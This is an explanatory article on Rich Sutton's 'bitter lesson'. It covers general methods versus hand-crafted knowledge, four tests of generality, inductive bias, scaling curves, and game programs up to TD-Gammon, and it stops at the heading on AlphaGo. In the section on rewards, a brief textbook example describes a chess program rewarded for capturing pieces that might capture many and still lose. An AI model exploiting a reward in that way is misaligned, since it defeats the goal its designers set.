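# Sutton's bitter lesson: what counts as a general method and what counts as hand-crafted human knowledge

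## What does the bitter lesson say?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation end up beating methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a domain. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, drew this conclusion from seventy years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, March 2019). He called the lesson bitter because the winning approach was usually not the one researchers were fond of.

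The phrase has spread well beyond universities. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, the interviewer Sonya Huang told Sutton that it may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings, where people ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled". When investors and engineers judge whole research programmes this way, it matters a great deal which methods count as general and which as hand-crafted.

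Sutton's field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without being given the right answers. A chess program, for instance, might get a reward only for winning the game. Sutton helped to found the field and won the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for that work. He is therefore not neutral about the contest he describes. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that he was "always hoping or rooting for the simple basic principles".

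### Two ways to value a chess piece

A chess program can choose a move by search. It tries each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on for a few moves ahead, and keeps the line that turns out best. The search can rarely reach the end of the game, so the program also needs a way to score the positions where it stops.

The simplest way is to count material. Beginners learn from chess books that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. A programmer can type in those values and have the program add up each side's pieces. The piece counts are features, which are quantities that a program computes from its input and uses to make a decision. The piece values are hand-crafted knowledge, because people worked them out and put them into the program.

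A program can also learn piece values itself. In the doctoral thesis *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, Smith (1999) started every piece at a value of 1 and gave the program no chess knowledge except the rules. The program played 10,000 games against itself (self-play), searching four half-moves ahead. After each move it calculated its material balance v, the total value of its own pieces minus its opponent's, and converted it into an estimated chance of winning with the S-shaped curve P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). In one run a pawn ended up worth 0.60 on this scale, so a two-pawn lead gave v = 1.2 and a winning chance of 0.77. Whenever the estimate changed from one move to the next, the program adjusted its piece values so that the earlier estimate would have been closer to the later one. Sutton introduced this technique, temporal-difference learning, in 1988.

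With a pawn set to 1, that run ended as follows:

| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' books | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Learned from self-play | 1 | 2.76 | 3.36 | 4.57 | 11.00 |

The small differences between the two rows lead to different moves. Trading a rook for a bishop and two pawns is even by the book, at five points each, but by the learned values the player who gives up the rook gets 5.36 points for 4.57. Trading a queen for two bishops and a knight is also even by the book, but the learned values favour keeping the queen. Smith then played the learned values from each of five separate runs against the book values for 2,000 games, with otherwise identical programs. The learned values scored 58 or 59 percent every time. One caveat in the thesis is that both programs judged positions by material alone, and the best piece values might differ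 in a program that also weighed, say, the safety of the king.

A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given position. It lets a program learn from events long before the final result. Sutton explained to Patel that capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, which immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture.

The program still depended on Smith's decision to describe a position by its piece counts, and it learned only five numbers. A neural network can learn some of the description too. It has layers of simple units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions or far more. Sutton's *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides that predates the essay, described deep learning as learning the weights of a many-layered network from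 examples. If the network receives only the positions of the pieces, its middle layers can come to compute features that nobody listed in advance.

The practical difference between a general method and hand-crafted knowledge becomes apparent when the problem changes. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes how AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by self-play, played nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling and one in which pawns can move sideways. The value of familiar openings changed with the rules. For example, the Chigorin Defence, which is playable but slightly inferior in ordinary chess, looked close to a forced loss once pawns could move sideways. AlphaZero's learning procedure can be rerun with the new rules and more computer time, whereas a programmer with a hand-made table of good openings would need an expert in the new game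 to revise it, and no such expert exists.

### From cheap computation to a rule for researchers

Sutton's argument starts with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This is a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. In his slides, Sutton puts the historical trend at a doubling of computer power per $1,000 every 18 months. At that pace, the same money buys four times as much computation at the end of a three-year project as at the start, and about a thousand times as much after fifteen years.

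Sutton argued that most researchers work as though the computation available to them will stay constant. In that case, building in what they know about chess or speech would be one of the only ways to do better, and it does improve results within the length of a grant or a doctorate. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Methods that can use it keep improving after methods with built-in knowledge have made most of their gains.

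Sutton granted that researchers could in principle both build in human knowledge and make use of more computation, but he gave three reasons why they tend not to. Time spent on one approach is unavailable for the other. People become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. And built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less suited to using more computation. Only the last reason is technical, and the essay contains no measurements to support it.

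What it does contain is history. Sutton went through chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and drew four observations from them:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and is satisfying to the researcher.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even holds back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

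Some of these claims are easier to establish than others. Anyone can check the first against old conference papers. The second includes the word "always", so a single system that got worse when its builders added knowledge would refute it. The third includes the claim that knowledge *holds back* progress. This is harder still to establish, because it depends on what the same researchers would have achieved had they worked on something else. Four histories in which the general method eventually won are evidence for a plateau, but much weaker evidence that the earlier work did harm.

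Sutton singles out search and learning because he saw no obvious point at which either stops benefiting from more computation. With more computation, a search can examine more possibilities, and a learning program can play more games or adjust more weights. The two also work together. Smith's chess program used search to choose its moves while it learned what the pieces were worth, and it failed to learn from entirely random play.

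In the essay's last paragraph, Sutton advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can". His earlier slides drew the same contrast between "design", which means engineering an AI to work the way we think our own intelligence works, and "meta-design", which means designing only general principles and algorithms and leaving the rest to computation and data.

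Sutton's advice is more sweeping than the history behind it. In his paragraph on vision, he praised modern neural networks for using *only* convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in an image, and certain kinds of invariance. Both are assumptions about images that people chose to build in, and the second looks much like a symmetry. So one of his success stories kept the kind of assumption he tells researchers, in his closing paragraph, to leave out.

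### Weak methods and strong methods

The essay was a late contribution to an old argument. Sutton told Patel that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they relied on general principles alone, while "strong" methods drew their power from human knowledge about the task. In 2025 he said that "the weak methods have just totally won".

In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977), Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a field that had already tried general methods and given them up. According to Goldstein and Papert, researchers in the late 1950s and early 1960s had hoped that a few powerful techniques, chiefly search and theorem proving, would be enough. A decade of experience then showed that such programs were "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that involve a lot of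 knowledge. They wrote that the field had moved from a "power" strategy, which seeks more computation or better all-purpose algorithms, to a "knowledge" strategy, which seeks better ways to represent and use particular facts. They expected faster hardware to be useful, especially for vision and speech, but did not think hardware was the fundamental difficulty.

The knowledge strategy produced expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules that their builders collect by interviewing specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was the approach's best-known champion. IEEE Computer Society's *Edward A. Feigenbaum* records his motto that knowledge "is power". In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Douglas Lenat turned the motto into a "Knowledge Principle": a system performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use.

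Lenat and Feigenbaum's showpiece was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one formula, C20H43N, geometry allowed nearly 43 million arrangements of the atoms. Rules about chemical valence cut the number to about 14.7 million. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, followed by first principles of chemistry, brought it down to roughly 1.1 million, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left one. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that a machine with 43 million processors could match that speed-up, perhaps by 1995, but that it could already have been achieved in 1965 by talking to some chemists.

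The work in a search often grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If each further step multiplies the work by ten, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Faster hardware reduces search time by a constant factor, while knowledge can reduce the growth rate itself by ruling out most of the options at each step. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum did allow that a large enough speed-up might be sufficient without knowledge for special tasks with a fixed target, such as beating all humans at chess or understanding spoken words in real time. They had therefore partly conceded two of the four fields that Sutton later used as evidence.

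The argument about growth rates is strong against search alone but weaker against learning. Smith's program used computation to produce knowledge (what a queen is worth) and then used that knowledge to guide its search. Both camps can agree that a capable system must know a great deal, but they disagree about how it should acquire that knowledge.

Lenat and Feigenbaum answered this too, arguing that a program that knows little learns slowly, so learning could not provide the initial knowledge. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' wishful thoughts. People would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand, one piece at a time. This was the plan for Cyc, Lenat's attempt to encode the unwritten common sense that everybody shares, such as the fact that water flows downhill. Expert systems were brittle because they lacked this common sense. For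 example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty old car with measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that fewer than a million entries would make a significant difference, and that writing them would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They expected that the system would then learn faster by reading than people could type, and would eventually make its own discoveries.

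Cyc grew to around 30 million assertions and took some 2,000 person-years, ten times the planned labour, but the take-off in learning never came. Cyc was the most determined test the knowledge strategy ever had, and it went roughly as Sutton's third observation would suggest, though one project's failure can't settle a dispute this wide. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, later learned a great deal of common sense, but they learned it from text that people wrote, and Sutton counts them as both an example of his lesson and a counterexample.

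### What Sutton does not claim

Sutton's essay supports the "soft" reading of the bitter lesson, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes this from the "hard" reading, which people often adopt, that scale is enough. Sutton does not say that any method will succeed on a large enough computer. Most methods eventually stop improving with more computation, and he singles out search and learning because he thinks these two do not.

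Sutton later made this more explicit in a conversation with Sequoia Capital, where he paraphrased a recent post on X in which he had tried to state the lesson in 26 words. He said researchers should not let human knowledge distract them, as it has many times before, and should focus on methods that scale with computation, like search and learning. He added that "You need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale. So researchers can use their ingenuity to improve the procedure for finding solutions, rather than to design the solutions themselves.

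Sutton also does not hold that knowledge is useless or that every system must start from nothing. The second of his four observations is that building in knowledge helps, at least for a while. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he only seems hostile to prior knowledge because everyone else neglects learning. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), a report on a talk at MIT, describes him predicting that future textbooks will tell readers to build in "some good domain knowledge". In the same lecture, he described his own goal as a mind that contains nothing specific to the world, with a core that might fit into about five pages of code.

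Sutton takes back much of these concessions when he turns to practice. He told Patel that in every past case researchers could have started with human knowledge and then moved on to the scalable method. There was never any reason why that had to be bad, he said, but it "has always turned out to be bad". Asked why, he suggested that people get locked into the knowledge approach, though he said this was speculation. Later in the interview he called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

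Sutton has been less careful about what counts as human knowledge, a term his essay never defines. Several parts of Smith's small chess program could qualify. The program worked out the value of a queen for itself, but people supplied the rules of chess, the decision to describe a position by counting pieces, and the rule for learning from its own predictions.

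## What could make a method general?

Sutton's essay contains several standards for calling a method general, and his readers have added another. These standards can conflict, so two people can agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether its method is general, because one judges it by how it improves with computation and the other by what its designers built into it by hand.

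### Four tests

The standard Sutton states most directly is that a method should "continue to scale with increased computation", even when the amount of computation becomes very great. A method passes this scaling test if its performance keeps rising as people give it more computation. Nobody can apply the test to a new method with much confidence until somebody has run the method with large amounts of computation.

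A method passes the discovery test if its design includes a way of finding content, and not the content itself. Sutton's meta-methods are meant to pass, since he writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". In chess, temporal-difference learning passes because it is a procedure for learning what a queen is worth. A table that lists the queen at nine points fails because it already contains the value.

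Under the transfer test, a method is general if people can move it to a new domain without new work on that domain. AlphaZero's learning procedure passes when the rules of chess change, as long as somebody supplies the new rules. The test applies to the method and not to the trained system, since a network that has learned chess can't play Go. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, rely on this difference to argue for specialised AI systems while accepting the bitter lesson. In their view, people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

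Under the override test, which is not in Sutton's essay, a method is general if data can overrule whatever people built into it. The idea comes from the study of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions to others before it has seen any data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which rule out some solutions from the start, from soft inductive biases, which only make some solutions preferable. A chess program that starts by valuing the queen at nine points has a soft bias if it adjusts that value as it plays, and a restriction bias if the value is fixed.

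### The tests on four cases

Convolution is a good first example because Sutton accepts it. For a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a network layer that connects each of the 1,024 pixels to each of 1,024 units has over a million weights. A convolutional layer that applies one filter of 3 by 3 pixels at every position has only nine. Training determines the nine weights, but people decided that the same nine should apply everywhere, so convolution only partly passes the discovery test. It fails the override test because no picture can make the layer use one filter at the top and another at the bottom.

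Whether convolution passes the scaling test depends on the domain. Sutton cites it as a success for images, but it scaled poorly on text when Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 language models of ten designs for *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. One design used lightweight convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. When it grew from 741 million to 2.3 billion weights, its ability to predict text hardly changed, and its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 76.8 to 73.3. The Transformer, the standard design for language models, lets each word draw on every other word. Its GLUE score rose from 86.4 to 87.8 over a similar increase in size.

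Convolution transfers to other kinds of data better than one might expect. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special connection, so convolution's assumption that they are related is wrong. Small convolutional networks still made good predictions.

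Tree search, which chess programs use, is one of Sutton's two model examples. More computation lets it look further ahead, and it finds moves rather than storing them. It also works for any game whose rules someone can program. But it fails the override test. If the programmer gets the castling rule wrong, a faster computer will only get better at playing by the wrong rule, and no collection of real games will correct the mistake unless someone adds a learning method.

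A hand-written grammar consists of rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". The parser, the program that applies these rules, can search for every analysis they allow, but once it has found them all, more computation doesn't help. The grammar is content specific to one language, so a linguist would have to write a new one for Japanese. If the rules forbid "me and him went home", the parser rejects the sentence however many people say it.

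The last case is a labelled dataset, such as a million photographs with a person's description of each. Larger networks and longer training can extract more from the same labels, but only up to a point. The labels are content that people supplied, and a hospital that wants a program to read X-rays needs radiologists to make new ones. The labels do pass the override test, because each one is data that enough contrary examples can outweigh.

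| | Scaling | Discovery | Transfer | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Yes for images, poorly for text | Partly | Often | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the rules | No |
| Hand-written grammar | No | No | No | No |
| Labelled dataset | Up to a point | No | No | Yes |

Only the grammar gets the same result in every column. The override test differs most from the others, since tree search fails it and a million human judgements pass. It would be a poor definition of generality, but it is useful for telling whether a mistake in the built-in knowledge will be permanent. The scaling and discovery tests are closer to what Sutton means, but even they can give different results. On images, convolution passes the scaling test but only partly passes the discovery test.

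### Why no learner starts from nothing

Making the discovery test as strict as possible, so that only a learner with no assumptions would count as general, can't settle the matter. The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s, show why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use breakfast as an example to explain them in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

Suppose someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and has to predict beforehand whether it will be tasty or bad, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. A prediction method must give an answer for each of seven possible records (one empty, two of one day and four of two days), so there are 2^7 = 128 possible methods.

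The method that always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The method that always predicts the opposite of yesterday has the same totals, though in different histories, and so does every other method. If the eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Learning is impossible in such a world, so all learners do equally badly there, but nobody has given a good reason to think that our world is like that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need the assumption. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does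 well.

Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, whether or not its designer thought about it. Smith's chess program could only value a position as a weighted sum of its pieces. No setting of its five weights could make a pair of bishops worth more than twice a single bishop, so the program could not have learned this however many games it played.

Goldblum and colleagues argue against the further claim that each domain needs its own specially designed learner. Data from very different domains tend to contain simple patterns, in the sense that a short program could reproduce much of their structure. Neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that the probability GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula behind it. Even untrained networks with random weights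 were biased toward simple sequences. This bias, rather than anything specific to images, accounts for most of convolution's success on the airline tables. A single bias toward simplicity can therefore be useful in many domains.

Computation can also do some of the work of choosing a bias. Suppose a practitioner has 100 million candidate models and picks whichever does best on 20,000 examples that none of them trained on. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with more than 99 percent probability, the winner's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples, even though it was picked from so many. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. People still have to write the candidates, but they no longer need to know which one suits the domain.

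A soft bias can guide a learner without permanently limiting it. Wilson illustrates this by fitting a curve to some points. A polynomial of degree 15 can fit the noise in a small dataset, while one of degree 2 can never follow a complicated pattern. Wilson keeps all the powers of x but adds a penalty of γ^j·w_j² for the coefficient w_j on x^j, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty for a coefficient on x^10 is 512 times the penalty for an equally large one on x. The fit then uses high powers only when the data justify the larger penalty. In Wilson's experiments, this did at least as well as both alternatives on every problem and with every amount of data.

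The same approach works for symmetries. Wilson describes networks with a soft preference for treating rotated inputs alike. On molecules, whose energy doesn't depend on their orientation, the soft preference worked as well as a hard constraint. It did much better than the constraint when the data had only an approximate symmetry or none.

### Which knowledge, or whether?

Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of Oxford, objected to Sutton's essay in 2019. He argued that every successful system contains some human knowledge, so the question is which knowledge to build in, not whether to build any in. In his account, researchers tried many ideas, discarded most of them and kept the few that worked, such as convolution. If that is right, the discarded ideas show only that most proposals fail, as they do in any science. Whiteson also drew the opposite conclusion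 from Sutton about complexity. He argued that because the world is so complicated, search and learning cannot cope with it unless good assumptions narrow the possibilities.

Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio argue that a system needs particular inductive biases to deal reliably with situations unlike its training data, and that scale alone won't supply them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts their position with Sutton's.

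Sutton's methods do contain assumptions, so his best reply is to accept Whiteson's question and answer that we should build in assumptions about how to learn and leave assumptions about the world to the learner. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), summarises what he would build in. Every component of his agent keeps learning, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. It also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far a single experience can move that weight. The design includes nothing specific to space, objects or language, so it does well on the discovery and transfer tests.

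Under this reply, designers can also build in some domain knowledge, provided that the agent can outgrow it. In his MIT lecture, which The Tech reported, Sutton said "Sure, we can build domain knowledge in", but insisted that the agent must also be able to become more complex while it is in use. He argued that the world is too big for anyone to prepare for in advance, partly because it contains other people, whose minds are as complicated as one's own. The designers' knowledge may therefore be a good start, but the agent will eventually need more than they gave it.

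This position is better than the essay's blunt advice, and it requires conceding less than it seems to. Whiteson's argument shows that assumptions are unavoidable, but not that they have to be about chess or vision. Sutton has yet to demonstrate the alternative, though. He told the MIT audience that he couldn't show large-scale examples of his architecture, mainly because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet. Convolution is also still awkward for him because it is a hard assumption about space. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would count the design of the learning machinery as human ingenuity too.

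Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, quoted in Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay, thinks that the bitter lesson applies more to domains where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Physicists have an exact rule that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, but nobody can state exactly what makes a photograph look like a cat. On this view, Sutton and Whiteson could each be right about different domains.

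### What built-in knowledge does to an error curve

One can make the disagreement more precise by plotting a method's error against the computation it uses. A common formula for such a curve is

error = floor + a·C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, a sets how much removable error there is at the start, b sets how steeply that error falls, and the floor is what remains however large C becomes. Built-in knowledge can change each of the three numbers.

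Theory gives examples of the two helpful changes. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) worked out how much a learner gains when its designers build in a true symmetry. Their result is about data, not computation, and about a simpler type of learner than a neural network. Suppose the right answer for a picture stays the same under quarter-turns. There are four such rotations, so each example counts as four, which lowers the whole curve without changing its slope.

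A continuous symmetry can do more, because it can reduce the number of dimensions. Suppose the average temperature on a planet depends on latitude but not on longitude. A model with this symmetry built in has to learn a function of one variable instead of two. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula, the error falls in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smooth the function is. With s = 2, going from two dimensions to one changes the exponent from −0.67 to −0.80. This makes the error curve steeper, so the advantage grows with every additional example. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports measurements of steeper curves of this kind in real networks that predict the forces between atoms.

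A false assumption built into a method can set a minimum error rate that no amount of data or computation will lower. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) consider a program that reads handwritten digits and must, by design, give the same answer when the picture is upside down. This is harmless for a 0 or an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9. Wang and colleagues prove that the best such a program can do is choose the most common answer among the inputs it has to treat alike. If all ten digits are equally common and an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9, it will misread at least one digit in ten.

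To see how these effects combine, suppose that a hand-built system has an error of 0.20 + 0.30·C^(−0.5) and a general one has an error of 0.02 + 0.98·C^(−0.25). The hand-built system starts with half the error and improves faster at first, but one of its assumptions is slightly wrong, so its error never falls below 0.20. If that assumption were true, its error would be 0.02 + 0.30·C^(−0.5), as shown in the last column of the table, where the 0.02 is noise that no method can predict.

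| Computation C | Hand-built, assumption false | General | Hand-built, assumption true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 690 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With the false assumption, the curves cross near C = 690. If computation per dollar doubles every 18 months, as in Sutton's slides, a three-year project on a fixed budget goes from C = 1 to C = 4. The hand-built system still makes half as many errors as the general method when the project ends, so its builders have good reason to be pleased. The curves cross after about 14 years. After that, more computation keeps improving the general method but barely improves the hand-built system.

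This is the pattern Sutton describes, but the example also shows how much his argument leaves open. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" in the essay gives no guidance, because it could mean five years or a hundred. In the example, anyone who needed a working system within a decade would have been right to choose the hand-built one. A researcher who has seen only the results up to C = 100 can't easily tell whether the curves will cross, because the hand-built system is ahead at every point so far, whether its assumption is true or false.

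If the assumption is true and adds no floor, the general method never overtakes the hand-built system, though the gap eventually becomes small because both errors approach 0.02. The assumption can save a great deal of computation. To reach an error of 0.05, the hand-built system needs C = 100 and the general one needs about 1.1 million. Whether the hand-built system falls behind in the long run therefore depends on whether its assumption is wrong in a way that data can't correct, not on whether the assumption came from people.

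Real scaling curves sometimes cross. One of the ten designs that Tay and colleagues tested was the Evolved Transformer, which mixes convolution with the Transformer's usual operations. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tasks, it beat the standard Transformer by 57.1 to 56.9 at the smallest size and by 66.2 to 65.3 at the next. It trailed by 70.5 to 74.0 at the third size and by 78.3 to 81.5 at the largest. The standard Transformer gained the most from scale of the ten designs, although it wasn't the best at every size. This supports the point that a small test can pick the wrong design. It is weak evidence against relying on human knowledge, because an automated search found the Evolved Transformer, while people designed the standard Transformer that overtook it.

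### Goals and knowledge

Even a system that learns everything else needs someone to choose its goal. In reinforcement learning, people do this by defining a reward, a number that the program receives at each step, and the program learns to make the total as large as possible. If choosing the reward counted as hand-crafted knowledge, no reinforcement-learning system could be general.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in the reinforcement learning textbook that Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, says the reward should specify *what* the program should achieve, not how. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If it were rewarded for taking pieces, it might find a way to take many and still lose the game. A footnote adds that this kind of knowledge is better put in the program's initial policy, its starting way of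 choosing moves, or in its initial value function. Experience can then revise the knowledge, so this advice satisfies the override test.

The textbook's other examples show how much of a reward is a matter of preference. In one, a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The −3 reflects a judgement that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good, and an office with busier staff might prefer −10. Neither number contains any information about how to find cans or save power.

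*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper that Sutton co-wrote, takes the separation to its extreme. In its account, a squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the location, all in service of that one goal. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would similarly have to learn the abilities it needs to earn that reward, although somebody would still have to decide how to measure cleanliness.

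A reward defines the task, so its failures on the tests for knowledge don't matter in the same way. It would do badly on them because a new task usually needs a new reward, which a person has to write, and because no record of chess games could show that winning is the wrong aim. A programmer who enters the wrong value for a queen has made a mistake about chess that play can expose, but one who rewards the program for losing has set it a different task.

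In practice, goals and knowledge about how to achieve them are often mixed. The textbook also describes a robot arm that gets +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movements. If the owner wants smooth movement for its own sake, perhaps because people work nearby, the penalty is part of the goal. If the designer added it because they believed smooth arms drop fewer objects, it is knowledge about how to do the job, and the robot might have found a better way without it. Labelled datasets have the same ambiguity. When a person labels a photograph of a tomato "vegetable", the label records something about what is in the picture, but also how that person wants food sorted, which no amount of computation could work out from the pixels.

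## What human knowledge was taken out of game-playing programs, and what stayed?

Board games make it unusually easy to list what people put into a program, because the goal is just to win. Besides that goal, people can supply the rules, a way to represent the board, expert ideas about good positions, human games to copy, and the design of the search or the network. From Deep Blue in 1997 to MuZero in 2019, most of the landmark programs did without something that an earlier one had needed, but people still supplied a few of these things for every program.

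### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Sutton attributes the victory to "massive, deep search". According to *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999), the machine had 480 custom chess chips that together examined well over 100 million positions a second. Hsu had designed an earlier machine, Deep Thought, with colleagues, partly to see what would happen if they made an existing type of chess machine about a thousand times faster.

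The chips also contained a lot of human knowledge about chess. Each one scored positions with a formula built from about 8,000 features that people had designed, covering pawn structure, king safety and other aspects of the game. Grandmasters helped prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions. When the game left that book, the program could still use statistics from a database of 700,000 human games.

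Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996. For the rematch, IBM's team more than doubled the number of chips, but it also raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, some of them to address weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. Because speed and knowledge increased together, we can't tell from the two matches which one changed the result.

Sutton's account is still fair if Deep Blue is compared with the programs of the researchers he calls "human-knowledge-based", who hoped to need much less search. Deep Blue's knowledge was simple enough for one chip to apply about two million times a second. But Deep Blue is a poor example of a general method winning without human knowledge, because learning played little part in it, as Sutton acknowledges, and its 8,000 features would have been useless for any other game.

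### Backgammon with and without expert features

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, had already built a backgammon program that relied much less on human knowledge. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces (called checkers) around a track, and a player can send a lone enemy checker back to the start. The dice make deep search impractical. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, which gives some 400 continuations per half-move, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Looking just two half-moves ahead means considering over 170,000 positions.

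Programmers therefore relied on expert judgement, but this is very hard to turn into a formula, and experts are sometimes wrong, as Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. His earlier program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad, but played only at a strong intermediate level.

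Tesauro trained TD-Gammon with temporal-difference learning, which Smith's chess program later used to learn the value of a queen. The network chose the moves for both sides. Its weights were random at the start, so it played very badly at first, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play.

In the first experiments, the network received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro calls these experiments "completely knowledge-free", meaning that the network started with no knowledge of good play, though he still supplied the rules and the board encoding.

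Next he gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's hand-designed features as extra inputs, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. The resulting networks, which became TD-Gammon proper, were far better than any earlier program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. Version 2.0, with more training and a shallow search, lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon with shallow lookahead by then played better than the best humans.

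These results show a difference between two kinds of human knowledge that Sutton's essay treats together. Experts' ideas about what to look at improved self-play, but copying experts' moves worked less well than self-play. An earlier paper by Tesauro found that self-taught networks beat comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert data. With an input like "probability of being hit", the network can learn how much that probability matters, whereas recorded expert moves include the experts' mistakes. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", a bold move that leaves a checker exposed, and a program trained to imitate the experts of 1990 would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a quieter move. After a few top players tried it and won tournaments, slotting virtually disappeared.

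Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to play chess using temporal differences*, report "lingering disappointment" that several attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and Othello had failed. Tesauro had suggested why backgammon might be special. The dice push the program into a wide variety of positions and help ensure that even randomly played games end. Small changes in a backgammon position also tend to cause small changes in the chance of winning. A simple sum over the raw inputs, which is the first thing such a network learns, is already enough to play better than a typical human beginner. In chess, the value of a piece depends much more on where the other pieces are. The learning rule was general in form, but in the 1990s its success depended on having a suitable game.

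### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

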